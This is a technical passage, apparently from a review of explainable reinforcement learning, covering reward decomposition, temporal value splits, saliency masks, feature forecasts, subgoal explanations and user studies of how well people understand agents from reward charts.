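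One planned test uses a grid with treasures worth 10 and 1. In one broken version, the training code clips large rewards, and in another, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. Both faults can make the agent settle for small treasures, but the component values would distinguish them. If clipping limits every reward to 1, the large treasure is worth 1, 0.99 and 0.98 when it is one, two and three steps away. With the wrong discount factor, it is worth 10, 3 and 0.9 at those distances.

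Rachum and colleagues also predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom rather than the cause. This could happen with another of their planned faults, a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. The agent would cool the building too much, and its component values might correctly show that it was giving up energy savings to avoid overheating. A developer who then reduced the weight on overheating would save energy but leave the sensor broken. If someone later replaced the sensor, the agent might let the servers get too hot.

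## Adding timing, state features and subgoals

A crash entry of −4.0 in the racing car's table does not show whether the crash would happen at the next bend or twenty steps later, which objects on the road the forecast depends on, or where the car is trying to go. Researchers have added each of these kinds of information to Q-values or component values, and one team replaced the rewards with forecasts of other outcomes. The additions require more training and give the designer more choices to make and more forecasts to check.

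### When each reward is expected

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead of by type of reward. They give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down is worth 3.52. The two numbers look similar, but the rewards behind them arrive very differently:

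| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner.

In this method, called temporal reward decomposition, the network has N outputs for the next N rewards and one more for everything later:

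```
Q(s,a) = E[R₀] + γ E[R₁] + … + γ^(N−1) E[R_{N−1}] + E[ Σ_{t≥N} γ^t R_t ]
```

The entries sum to the Q-value for the same reason that component values do. To train them, the agent takes the action a′ with the highest total in the next state s′ and moves every forecast there one step later:

```
entry 0         target = r
entry i         target = γ · entry i−1 at (s′,a′)                      for i = 1, …, N−1
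final entry     target = γ · [ entry N−1 + final entry ] at (s′,a′)
```

The targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, and every entry uses the same next action, as in drQ. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the error in the total alone, but the entries didn't converge to the right values. This makes sense because a network can predict the right total while assigning rewards to the wrong steps.

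For long tasks, each output can cover a group of w steps instead of one. The published loss for these groups needs a correction because it sums w + 1 undiscounted rewards for the first group, while the definition requires the first w rewards, each with its own discount.

Towers and colleagues did not train their agents from scratch. They started from published DQN agents for three Atari games and trained a new network to copy each one, first on a million recorded steps and then on four million steps of play. These are the scores from one run with N = 25:

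| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Across three runs of each setting, increasing N did not reduce performance. Training took about 7 hours on one graphics card and was about 10 per cent slower than ordinary DQN, partly because the original agent had to run alongside the new one.

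The retrained agents' Q-values were also close to the originals'. However, agreement on scores and totals doesn't show whether the timing is right, and strictly speaking, the entries describe the retrained agent rather than the one it copied.

### Equal components, different timing

Splitting rewards by time can show a difference that the component values don't show. Suppose the racing car can overtake at the next bend or wait for a wider one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the car loses 10 points if it crashes.

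| | Steps from now | Expected progress | Chance of a crash | Progress value | Crash value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1% | 7.29 | −0.729 |
| Wait | 3 | 10 | 10% | 7.29 | −0.729 |

Every entry in the RDX is zero, but the timing shows that waiting brings more progress and a higher risk of crashing, both two steps later. A passenger could reasonably prefer either option, and a developer could see that the car would wait if it discounted future rewards less.

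This example splits the reward by type and by time at once. Towers and colleagues leave that combination to future work, but Ruggeri and colleagues give the formula for it in the study that fitted forecasts to a simulated taxi:

```
Q(s,a) = Σ_c Σ_t γ^t E[ R_c(s_t,a_t) ]
```

Nine components over 40 steps give 360 numbers for each action, so a program has to group or select them before showing them to anyone.

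Splitting by time can also reveal rewards that cancel out in the total. Exact potential-based shaping adds the same total value to every action, but its timing can differ between actions. If swerving first takes the car away from the goal, the chart will show a shaping loss now and an equal gain later. Designers should leave such shaping out of the chart.

### Reading and checking the timing

DQN agents for Atari limit each reward to between −1 and 1. In a game where the agent can only gain points, the undiscounted expected reward at a step is therefore the agent's estimated probability of scoring at that step. In one Space Invaders position, Towers and colleagues' agent predicted rewards after 6 and 15 steps with high confidence, while its predictions for the next two were spread over steps 23 to 24 and 30 to 40.

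Such a chart still contains only averages, so it can look the same in different situations. For example, 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24 could mean that the agent is certain to hit one alien at one of those steps, or that it has an even chance of hitting two.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested timing more directly by comparing their taxi forecasts with exact probabilities. The average errors were small, but some errors were large. They learned the value of the first h steps for every h, then subtracted neighbouring values to find each step's contribution. Removing the discount magnifies errors at distant steps. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 at step 30 becomes about 0.24. The method also works without discounting, which avoids this problem.

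The taxi forecasts showed the agent's plan, which a single Q-value would not. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. An operator could see from this that the policy changes plans between 9 and 10 units of fuel.

A different team from Towers and colleagues ran the taxi study and used a different algorithm, so the study supports the general idea that an agent can learn when rewards will arrive. It does not confirm the Atari results, because the taxi agent stored its forecasts in a table, while the Atari agents used large networks.

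*TalkToAgent* obtains timing information without retraining by simulating the most probable future after an action. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this ignores other possible futures. In their taxi task, each move has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic. The single most likely outcome of ten moves is no delay, but this happens only 35 per cent of the time. Simulating only that outcome could make a risky trip look safe, whereas averaging many simulated trips would show the risk.

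Timing is less informative when the only reward comes at the end of a task. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) studies language-model agents in this situation. After each step, it samples several ways the agent might finish and averages their final rewards. If 4 of 10 continuations sampled before a step succeed, and 7 of 10 sampled after it succeed, the estimated chance of success has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. A developer can use these estimates to find the steps where a task went well or badly, but not to learn which of several rewards the agent was pursuing.

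### Which parts of the state matter

Knowing which reward an agent expects, and when, does not explain what in the current situation led it to expect that reward. Saliency maps address this question, but they can mislead. In the game Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. Lu and colleagues found that the map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward rather than causing it.

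Their alternative, causal state distillation, learns a *mask* for each reward component. A mask is a grid of weights that keeps some parts of the state and suppresses others. If ψ(s) is the network's internal description of the state and m_i(s) is the mask for component i, the masked state is x_i = m_i(s) · ψ(s). Training combines four aims:

```
invariance       maximise   similarity of ψ(s) and ψ(s with the score display disturbed)
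sufficiency      minimise   ‖ Σ_i R_i(x_i,a) − r ‖
sparsity         minimise   the total size of the masks
little overlap   minimise   Σ_{i≠j} I(x_i ; x_j)
```

The network R_i predicts reward i from the masked state alone, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one masked state helps predict another. Sufficiency prevents the masks from hiding everything, sparsity prevents them from keeping everything, and the overlap term discourages them from all highlighting the same objects.

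Lu and colleagues built two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask receives only the total reward and learns to split it. It uses the masks to predict immediate rewards, but still computes Q-values from the full state. Q-Mask receives the component rewards separately and computes each component's value from the masked state.

### How well the masks worked

In Gopher, R-Mask's masks highlighted the farmer, the gopher and the ground, and looked clearer than Q-Mask's. On one step where the agent earned rewards for both the gopher and the hole, R-Mask predicted 0.827 and 0.199, close to the true values of 0.8 and 0.15.

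To test them, the researchers checked how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked states as from the full state. They also ran a "Lite" version without the sparsity and overlap terms:

| | Same action, Gopher | Share of state kept, Gopher | Same action, Ms. Pac-Man | Share of state kept, Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 65.8% | 0.435 |
| R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 88.2% | 0.932 |

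The full method did well in Gopher, where it kept much less of the state and still matched more of the agent's choices. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks removed information that would have changed about a third of the choices. The Lite version did better there mainly because it removed so little.

The researchers' overlap scores are harder to use because they describe higher scores as better in one place and lower scores as better in another. Their formula also adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts the shared part, which gives the total area covered rather than the overlap.

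The clearest test used a 4×4 grid much like the one in *RD2*, with a treasure worth 2 points and a monster worth −2. The correct masks are known because each reward depends only on the agent's position and that of the treasure or the monster. Over ten runs, Q-Mask's average deviation from the correct masks was 0.51 and R-Mask's was 1.91, where anything below 1 counted as effective. R-Mask was therefore less accurate in this test, although its pictures were more convincing in Atari.

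R-Mask's reward predictions in one state of this grid show another problem:

| Move | Treasure, true | Treasure, predicted | Monster, true | Monster, predicted | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto the treasure | 2 | 2.288 | 0 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Left, onto the monster | 0 | 0.287 | −2 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0 | 0.312 | 0 | −0.295 | 0.017 |
| Down | 0 | 0.280 | 0 | −0.262 | 0.018 |

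The totals are nearly right, but the method has added roughly 0.3 to the treasure reward on every move and subtracted about the same from the monster reward. This is the same ambiguity that lets a designer move a constant from fuel to progress, and it can change an explanation in the same way.

Masking can also hurt performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask scored 19.8 on the researchers' reward scale, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask. The researchers warn that poor state features and a poor policy can reinforce each other, which may partly explain the gap.

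### Is "causal" the right word?

Lu and colleagues' model separates causal parts of the state, which affect rewards and actions, from non-causal parts, which affect neither. But in the Atari games, their intervention disturbs only the score display, which they had already identified as non-causal. The other terms select any parts of the state that are enough to predict rewards. If a shadow always appeared under the gopher, a mask could keep the shadow and drop the gopher without making the predictions worse.

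R-Mask is also limited because its masks control the reward predictions but not the Q-values, so a part of the screen that a mask hides can still affect the agent's choice. Q-Mask comes closer to a causal explanation, since its component values use the masked state. But the network still calculates each mask from the full state, so the mask's shape can carry information about objects it hides.

The method therefore aims to be causal, but its results do not firmly establish that it is. A stronger test would remove each highlighted object from the game, one at a time, and measure how the component values and the action change. It would also remove objects outside the mask, which should make no difference.

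The method worked least well where rewards depended on related events. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player must eat an energy pill before eating ghosts, and the masks for pills and ghosts often looked alike. Both rewards depend on the same parts of the screen, so the masks can't be both accurate and separate. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to a violation of additivity, but the two rewards still add up to the score.

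### Forecasting outcomes instead of rewards

In the game CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives 1 point for every step until it fails. Reward decomposition has nothing to split here. Lin and colleagues, whose agent turns predicted features into a Q-value, avoid this problem because the features can be any named outcomes, such as how long the pole will lean dangerously to the left. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model has a separate training target for each part:

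```
forecasts    F_i(s,a)                              target = f_i + γ F_i(s′,a′)
Q-value      Q(s,a) = C( F_1(s,a), …, F_n(s,a) )   target = r + β Q(s′,a′)
```

Here f_i is the amount of feature i on the current step, C is the combining network, β is the discount factor for rewards, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The forecasts therefore describe the agent's greedy policy. The agent leaves the forecasts unchanged when it updates C, so the reward cannot make them less accurate.

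The method improves fidelity mainly because the agent's choice depends on the forecasts, which is not true of forecasts fitted after training, and because the forecasts all assume the same future policy, unlike those of HRA. Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts' accuracy by running the policy in simulation. By the end of training, the errors were small in CartPole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In CartPole the errors rose before they fell, because an early policy that always drops the pole is easy to predict.

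They also prove that a version that uses tables converges to the best policy and to forecasts as accurate as the designer wants. The proof assumes that the named features distinguish any situations that differ in value, and that the agent keeps its targets fixed long enough between updates. It is an open question whether this version still converges when the targets change after every update.

The forecasts did not make the agents play worse. Over ten runs in CartPole and Lunar Lander, ESP performed as well as ordinary DQN. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. An agent with the same 17-number bottleneck but no named features failed to learn, perhaps because it had no named forecasts to provide useful information to pass through the bottleneck.

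### What "sufficient" means without a sum

A program can select the positive half of an MSX using the shares that integrated gradients assigns to ESP's features. But even if the selected features' shares have a large enough total, those features may not be enough to produce the agent's choice.

Take the earlier agent that multiplies its speed and lane-keeping forecasts, and suppose it also subtracts fuel:

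| | Speed | Lane-keeping | Fuel | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rejected action | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of the difference | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.26 | +0.26 |

Lane-keeping's share of 0.28 outweighs fuel's 0.26, so the MSX lists lane-keeping as a sufficient reason. But if the chosen action improved lane-keeping and left speed at 0.5, its value would be 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.04, and the agent would prefer the other action. Better lane-keeping is worth 0.28 only if speed improves too. This problem doesn't arise when rewards are summed, because each advantage then has the same value whether or not the others are present.

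A program can check whether the listed advantages are enough to account for the agent's preference by recalculating the Q-value with only those advantages and all the disadvantages. If the preference disappears, the program should add another feature to the explanation.

### Faults that the forecasts revealed

Lin and colleagues found a fault in their CartPole agent by comparing mirror-image states. Near the right edge, the agent correctly pushed the cart left, and the explanation listed the edge as the main reason. Near the left edge, it again pushed left, towards failure, and the explanation listed the pole's angle. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, probably because it had rarely been there.

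In Tug of War, players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. Facing a heavy attack in the bottom lane, the agent had enough money to defend its base but bought only one building there and lost. It correctly forecast that buying more would protect the base, but its combining network gave more weight to the damage the agent could later do in the top lane. The agent had trained against one opponent and had probably never lost to such an attack, so Lin and colleagues suggest training it against more varied opponents.

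A chart of win probabilities would not have distinguished a bad forecast from a bad weighting of good forecasts. The explanations also exposed plain errors, such as a version with 131 features sometimes predicting a negative number of surviving troops.

The designer's choices matter as much here as in reward decomposition. For continuous quantities such as height, ESP often forecasts the sum of future changes, discounted so that later changes count for less. At γ = 0.99, a 1-metre descent 50 steps from now counts as only 0.61 metres, so labelling the column "future change in height" would mislead an operator who took the number literally.

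### Which goal an action serves

An action can make sense for several goals. Suppose a delivery robot turns left into a corridor that leads to both its charger and the parcel room. Its component values may show that turning left is better for deliveries and battery level, but not which place it will go to first. If going to either place first is equally good, the explanation is consistent with both plans.

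*Hierarchical Goals Contextualize Local Reward Decomposition Explanations* (Rietz et al., 2022) combines reward decomposition with hierarchical reinforcement learning. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. The explanation of each action includes the current subgoal, which makes the agent's next steps easier to predict.

For the delivery robot, the high-level explanation might be that charging first delays the parcel, which lowers the reward by 0.6, but reduces the risk of a flat battery, which raises it by 0.9. The low-level explanation might be that, on the way to the charger, turning left saves time, which raises the reward by 0.5, but increases the collision risk, which lowers it by 0.2. An operator who disagrees with the robot can then tell whether to question its goal or its route. Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to let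 each action be a whole movement, such as a grasp, instead of a small motor command.

Rietz and colleagues support their approach with a qualitative analysis of example explanations, including cases with several optimal policies. The analysis shows how a subgoal can resolve ambiguity in an explanation, but it doesn't measure how accurately people predict the agent's behaviour.

The hierarchy also makes fidelity harder to check. Low-level policies often receive an extra reward for reaching their subgoal, so their component values don't add up to the reward for the whole task. These values can also be wrong if the high-level policy abandons a subgoal early. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 10 for reaching a charger three steps away, and γ is 0.9. The bonus has an expected discounted value of 7.29 if the robot always finishes the trip, but only about 3.6 if the high-level policy abandons the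 trip half the time. The component values must account for these interruptions, or the explanation will describe a policy that the robot doesn't follow.

Someone also has to define the subgoals. Recent robot reward models may help, since many already divide a task into stages. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes models that recognise the current stage from images, estimate progress within it, or predict the time left. One of them, RynnValue, predicts a time that falls from 12 seconds to 0 as a robot places two objects. According to the survey, these quantities are not interchangeable. For example, a slower robot needs more time to finish, and a mistake about the current stage makes the progress estimate wrong.

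A stage label also differs from a subgoal that the agent uses to choose its actions. A camera-based model's label, such as "approaching the cup", describes how the task looks from outside. The robot's policy may have no such goal, and changing the label would not change what the robot does. In a hierarchical agent, a developer can test the subgoal by replacing it with another and checking whether the action changes.

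## Presenting the explanations to people

In Highway, a driving simulator used in several user studies, a car has five actions and three kinds of positive reward. A single state therefore has 15 component values, and adding timing or subgoals would multiply them. A designer has to decide which of these numbers to show, for which situations, and whether to present them in a chart or in words. Researchers have tested some of these choices on several hundred people, with mixed results.

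### What goes on the chart

Septon and colleagues showed their Highway participants all 15 values as bars. In a second study, on Pacman, they showed only the four bars for the action the agent chose, because several of the game's nine actions do the same thing. Four bars are easier to read than 15, but they can't show why the agent rejected the other actions.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) compared the chosen action with the agent's second choice. This partly solves the problem of choosing an alternative, but the second choice isn't always the one a person has in mind. For example, a passenger who asks why the car didn't brake will learn little from a comparison between two lanes.

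All these studies displayed component values, not the differences between them. They therefore provide no direct evidence that people understand an RDX or an MSX, even though researchers introduced both to make the values easier to read.

The choice of situations matters too, since nobody will read a chart for every step of a drive. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS, an existing method that selects the states where the choice of action makes the most difference to the composite value. Amitai and colleagues instead let the agent continue for seven steps after each of the two actions and compared the values of the states it reached:

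```
Highway (Septon)    I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a)
Pacman (Septon)     I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a)
Highway (Amitai)    I(s) = | V(state after chosen action) − V(state after second choice) |
```

Amitai and colleagues had tried selecting states by the gap in Q-values, but found that in the selected states the car returned to its original path after one different action, so the two futures looked almost the same.

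All three formulas use composite values, which may be a poor guide to an agent's priorities. The racing car's swerve trades 3.3 points of progress and fuel for 3.5 points of safety, but these methods would probably skip it because the gap is only 0.2. A state where one action is better in every respect could have a huge gap and show nothing about the trade-offs the agent would make. Selecting states with the largest conflicts between components might teach people more about the agent's priorities.

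### Describing and predicting an agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* divided 124 students with no background in AI into four groups. One group saw only the strategy game and its score. The others also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. The reward had six components, one for damaging and one for destroying each type of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

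Each participant worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they predicted which of the four quadrants the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, lists the four ideas that earned most of the marks: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

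| Comparison of written descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | .0123 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps, against everyone who did not | .0858 |
| Bars and maps together, against no explanation | .005 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, so the evidence for the bars is fairly strong and the evidence for the maps is weaker. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. Bars alone may still help, because with about 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

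People who saw the bars may also have had an advantage in the marking. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four ideas was that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. Some of them could have learned it from the tutorial without interpreting the bars' values.

No group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions, although the decisions varied so much in difficulty that a small improvement would have been hard to see. On four of them, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation were right. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On one of these, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest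 that the deciding factor was the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could show but the bars could not.

The bars did seem to help participants predict how the agent would treat enemy tanks. Many participants expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. At all three decisions with a tank on the map, both groups with bars predicted more accurately than both groups without them. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, so it needs to be tested in a new study. None of the six component names mentions tanks, so participants might have learned from the names alone that tanks counted for little. A future study could test this by giving one group the names without any values.

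### The cost of more information

The group that saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions. But at three of the 14 decisions, it made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. The researchers attribute this to overload. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because each of the four groups would come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance.

The timing data are more convincing. People with both explanations were the slowest and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Their extra time over the group with no explanation was greater than that of the bars group and the maps group combined. However, Anderson and colleagues add that people with both explanations could open up to four rows of saliency maps, while the maps-only group had at most one. Some of the extra time may therefore have been spent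 reading more maps rather than combining them with the bars.

People who saw the bars, with or without maps, also reported more mental effort on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = .007). Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for an explanation when they need one, which would save them from reading a chart for easy decisions.

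Amitai and colleagues found a similar conflict between usefulness and comfort. They showed people reward bars, videos of what would have followed each of the agent's two best actions, or both. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. In the main study, 115 people each saw one kind of display, and one group saw only ordinary videos of the agent. In a follow-up, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation.

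| Share of correct answers | Ordinary videos | Reward bars | Videos of both actions | Bars and videos of both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Follow-up | – | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The combination was clearly the most accurate, yet 26 of the 49 people in the follow-up ranked it last. They always saw it after the other two, so practice could have raised its score and tiredness could have lowered its ranking. Practice can't explain its success in the main study, where nobody saw more than one kind of display.

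The two explanations work well together, probably because the videos show what the actions look like on the road, while the bars show what reward the agent expects from each one. The same movement can often have several reasons. The agent may move the car right because it is rewarded for being in the right-hand lane or simply for changing lanes, and the bars can show which.

In the main study, people were most satisfied with the ordinary videos, which produced the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. A designer who chose a display by asking people which one they liked might well have rejected the one that taught them most.

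### Identifying an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare agents' priorities in the same way. After excluding careless answers, they had 127 participants for Highway and 159 for Pacman. They varied whether participants saw reward bars and whether the states came from HIGHLIGHTS or from a random sample of those the agent usually encountered. For each pair of rewards, participants could choose one as the agent's higher priority or answer that both had equal priority.

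Bars improved the answers in both environments, with p-values of .014 to .018 in Highway and below .001 in Pacman. The HIGHLIGHTS states helped only people without bars, and only in Pacman. Among people with bars, these states made no significant difference on average in either environment.

The researchers point to two agents for which the HIGHLIGHTS states may have helped people who already had bars. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants with bars were right 55 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS states and 44 per cent with random ones, but the margins of error overlap widely. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the HIGHLIGHTS states raised the success rate from 20 to 31 per cent, but guessing among the three answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

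These p-values don't isolate the effect of the bars, because people with bars saw still images while people without them saw short videos. Not seeing movement probably put the people with bars at a disadvantage, but a still image could also have helped them by focusing their attention on one decision. Amitai and colleagues found that adding bars to videos also helped, which supports the view that the bars themselves were useful.

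Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. They asked people which reward an agent prioritized and gave them a chart with one bar for each reward. One of their driving agents received points only for being in the right-hand lane, so the bars for its other two rewards should have stayed close to zero. People could answer those questions by comparing the heights of the bars, without understanding how the agent drove.

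The answer key for Pacman had a similar problem. The researchers couldn't tell what an agent preferred from its reward weights alone, because a ghost is worth at least 20 times as much as an ordinary pill but the maze contains far more pills. They therefore decided on the correct answers by watching each agent play and looking at its Q-values. Participants with bars saw some of the same Q-values, so their agreement with the key partly shows that they read the chart as the researchers did. A test like this can't show whether HRA's bars are faithful forecasts.

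A harder test would ask people something that the chart does not answer directly. They could study the bars for eight states and then predict what the car will do in a ninth, as the students in the strategy game had to. They could also say which roads they would let it drive on.

The bars did not make people feel better informed. In Highway, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pacman, satisfaction was about 5.4 out of 7 in both groups that saw bars, but it was just as high in the group that saw HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars, even though that group's answers were less accurate.

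### From charts to sentences

Many people would rather read a sentence than a bar chart. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents X-QMap, a system that provides both. It explains a robot arm's whole grasps instead of its small movements, which makes the goal of each action clear.

A simulated robot views a table of coloured cubes and bowls from above. For each action, it reaches for one point in a 320 × 160 image and picks up whatever is there. The shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour reward follows rainbow order, from 0 for red to 1 for purple. The agent learns a map of values for each component, adds the maps, and reaches for the point with the highest total. As in drQ, both components use the same next action during training. The robot made the best available choice about 91 per cent of the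 time, compared with 88 per cent for an agent that learned only the total.

A chart of all 51,200 actions would be useless, so X-QMap shows only the chosen action, the best action for colour alone and the best action for shape alone. These alternatives are a good selection because each shows what the robot would have done if it had chosen using only one of its rewards. Templates use the values of these actions to produce two kinds of sentence. One names the component that contributed most to the chosen object's value, and the other names the component that made the robot choose that object over a particular alternative.

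The first template names the component with the highest value as the main contributor, but that component may not be the reason for the choice. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the robot picks a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516. The template would name colour, but the nearest alternative has a slightly higher colour value, so colour counts against the blue cube and the robot picks it because of its shape value.

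For people who want to ask questions, Lu and colleagues give the same figures to ChatGPT, together with a description of the task. The figures in their example contain two errors, which appear when the differences are recalculated from the component values:

| | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected: blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A: another blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
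| B: red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Selected minus A, recalculated | −0.020 | +0.090 | +0.070 |
| Selected minus A, as given to ChatGPT | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Selected minus B, recalculated | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |
| Selected minus B, as given to ChatGPT | +0.54 | −0.279 | +0.261 |

The prompt didn't include totals for the differences. The last column adds them up, and neither sum matches the true difference in total value. The first error is more serious because it reverses a sign. According to those figures, the selected cube is worse than cube A in both colour and shape, so the robot should have picked A.

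ChatGPT's printed answers don't mention the contradiction. It correctly replied that the robot preferred the selected cube to B because of its colour, despite B's higher shape value. The wrong figure of −0.279 has the right sign, so it did not make this answer wrong. Nobody asked about cube A. ChatGPT would have given shape as the reason if it had used the component values, but it could not have given any reason from the supplied differences.

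Newer language models may be more likely to detect such a contradiction, but a program can do the subtraction instead. It can calculate the differences, check that they add up to the difference in total value, and withhold the explanation if they don't. It can then compare every number and every "higher" or "lower" in the finished explanation with the table. These checks matter even more when a language model has also split the reward into components, as in *TalkToAgent*, because errors can then enter at both stages.

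Even with correct arithmetic, "chosen for its shape" would be a baffling reason to prefer the selected object to cube A, because both are blue cubes. The shape value is the predicted points for picking up cubes, and it may be higher for the selected object because the gripper is more likely to hold the cube at that point. "More likely to pick up a cube" would be a better phrase for the template.

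The forecasts also look doubtful. A successful grasp of a cube earns a full point for shape, and later rewards can't be negative. A shape value of 0.516 therefore implies that the grasp fails almost half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that usually chooses well. An engineer looking at the numbers might suspect a problem, but a fluent sentence about the cube's shape gives readers no reason to.

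Lu and colleagues describe their explanations as easy to understand, but they did not test them on users. The examples show that templates and language models can put component values into words, but not whether people learn more from the words than from the bars.

### Spotting mistakes and making better decisions

An explanation should also help people notice when an agent is wrong and decide what to do about it. Recent studies have come closer to testing this, mostly with other kinds of explanation.

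Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
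|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward summaries split the forecast by time, not by type. They worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. They identified the other three goals about 30 per cent of the time on average. Component names would have made the task trivial, which again shows that much of the benefit of reward decomposition can come from the labels.

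People were also overconfident. When they used the reward summaries and said they were confident or very confident, they were right about 37 per cent of the time, hardly more often than average. Towers and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from people's ratings whether an explanation works. Several participants said the explanations or the task were confusing, so a better introduction might have improved the results.

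Understanding an agent doesn't guarantee a better decision either. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) explains agents by showing altered game images that would have made them act differently. In its study, these images helped people understand the agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a particular job. Reward bars might do better, since a job is easy to describe in terms of rewards, but this would need testing.

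The strongest evidence that people can learn to find an agent's faults comes from work on how they use explanations. The team behind the strategy-game experiment suspected that participants were struggling to work out how to study the agent, as well as to understand the agent itself. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a review procedure that the team adapted from the US Army. At each decision, people write down what they think should happen, what did happen, why it happened, and what they would change.

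*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with ten known faults in which everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people followed the AAR/AI procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the rest. They found more of the real faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The paper suggests that labelling each fault also helped people recognise when several problems were examples of the same fault.

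These explanations were diagrams of the future moves an agent had considered, so the result may not carry over to reward bars. Making a prediction first is probably not enough by itself, since the students in the strategy game also predicted every action and very few noticed the agent's "paranoia" about harming friendly units.

Rachum and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Altered game images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent. They warn that an explanation that helps a language model in their own planned benchmark may not help a person, and they suggest interviewing about a dozen programmers to see how well people and the model agree.

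None of these studies gave people a deliberately wrong reward chart. A simple experiment could swap the labels on two components for half the participants, showing the racing car's crash values under "fuel" and its fuel values under "crash". Everyone would then decide whether to take over from the car or let it drive on. If both groups trusted the car equally, the chart would be reassuring people without informing them. If people with the correct chart took over at the right moments more often than people with no chart, that would show the component values had helped them make better decisions.
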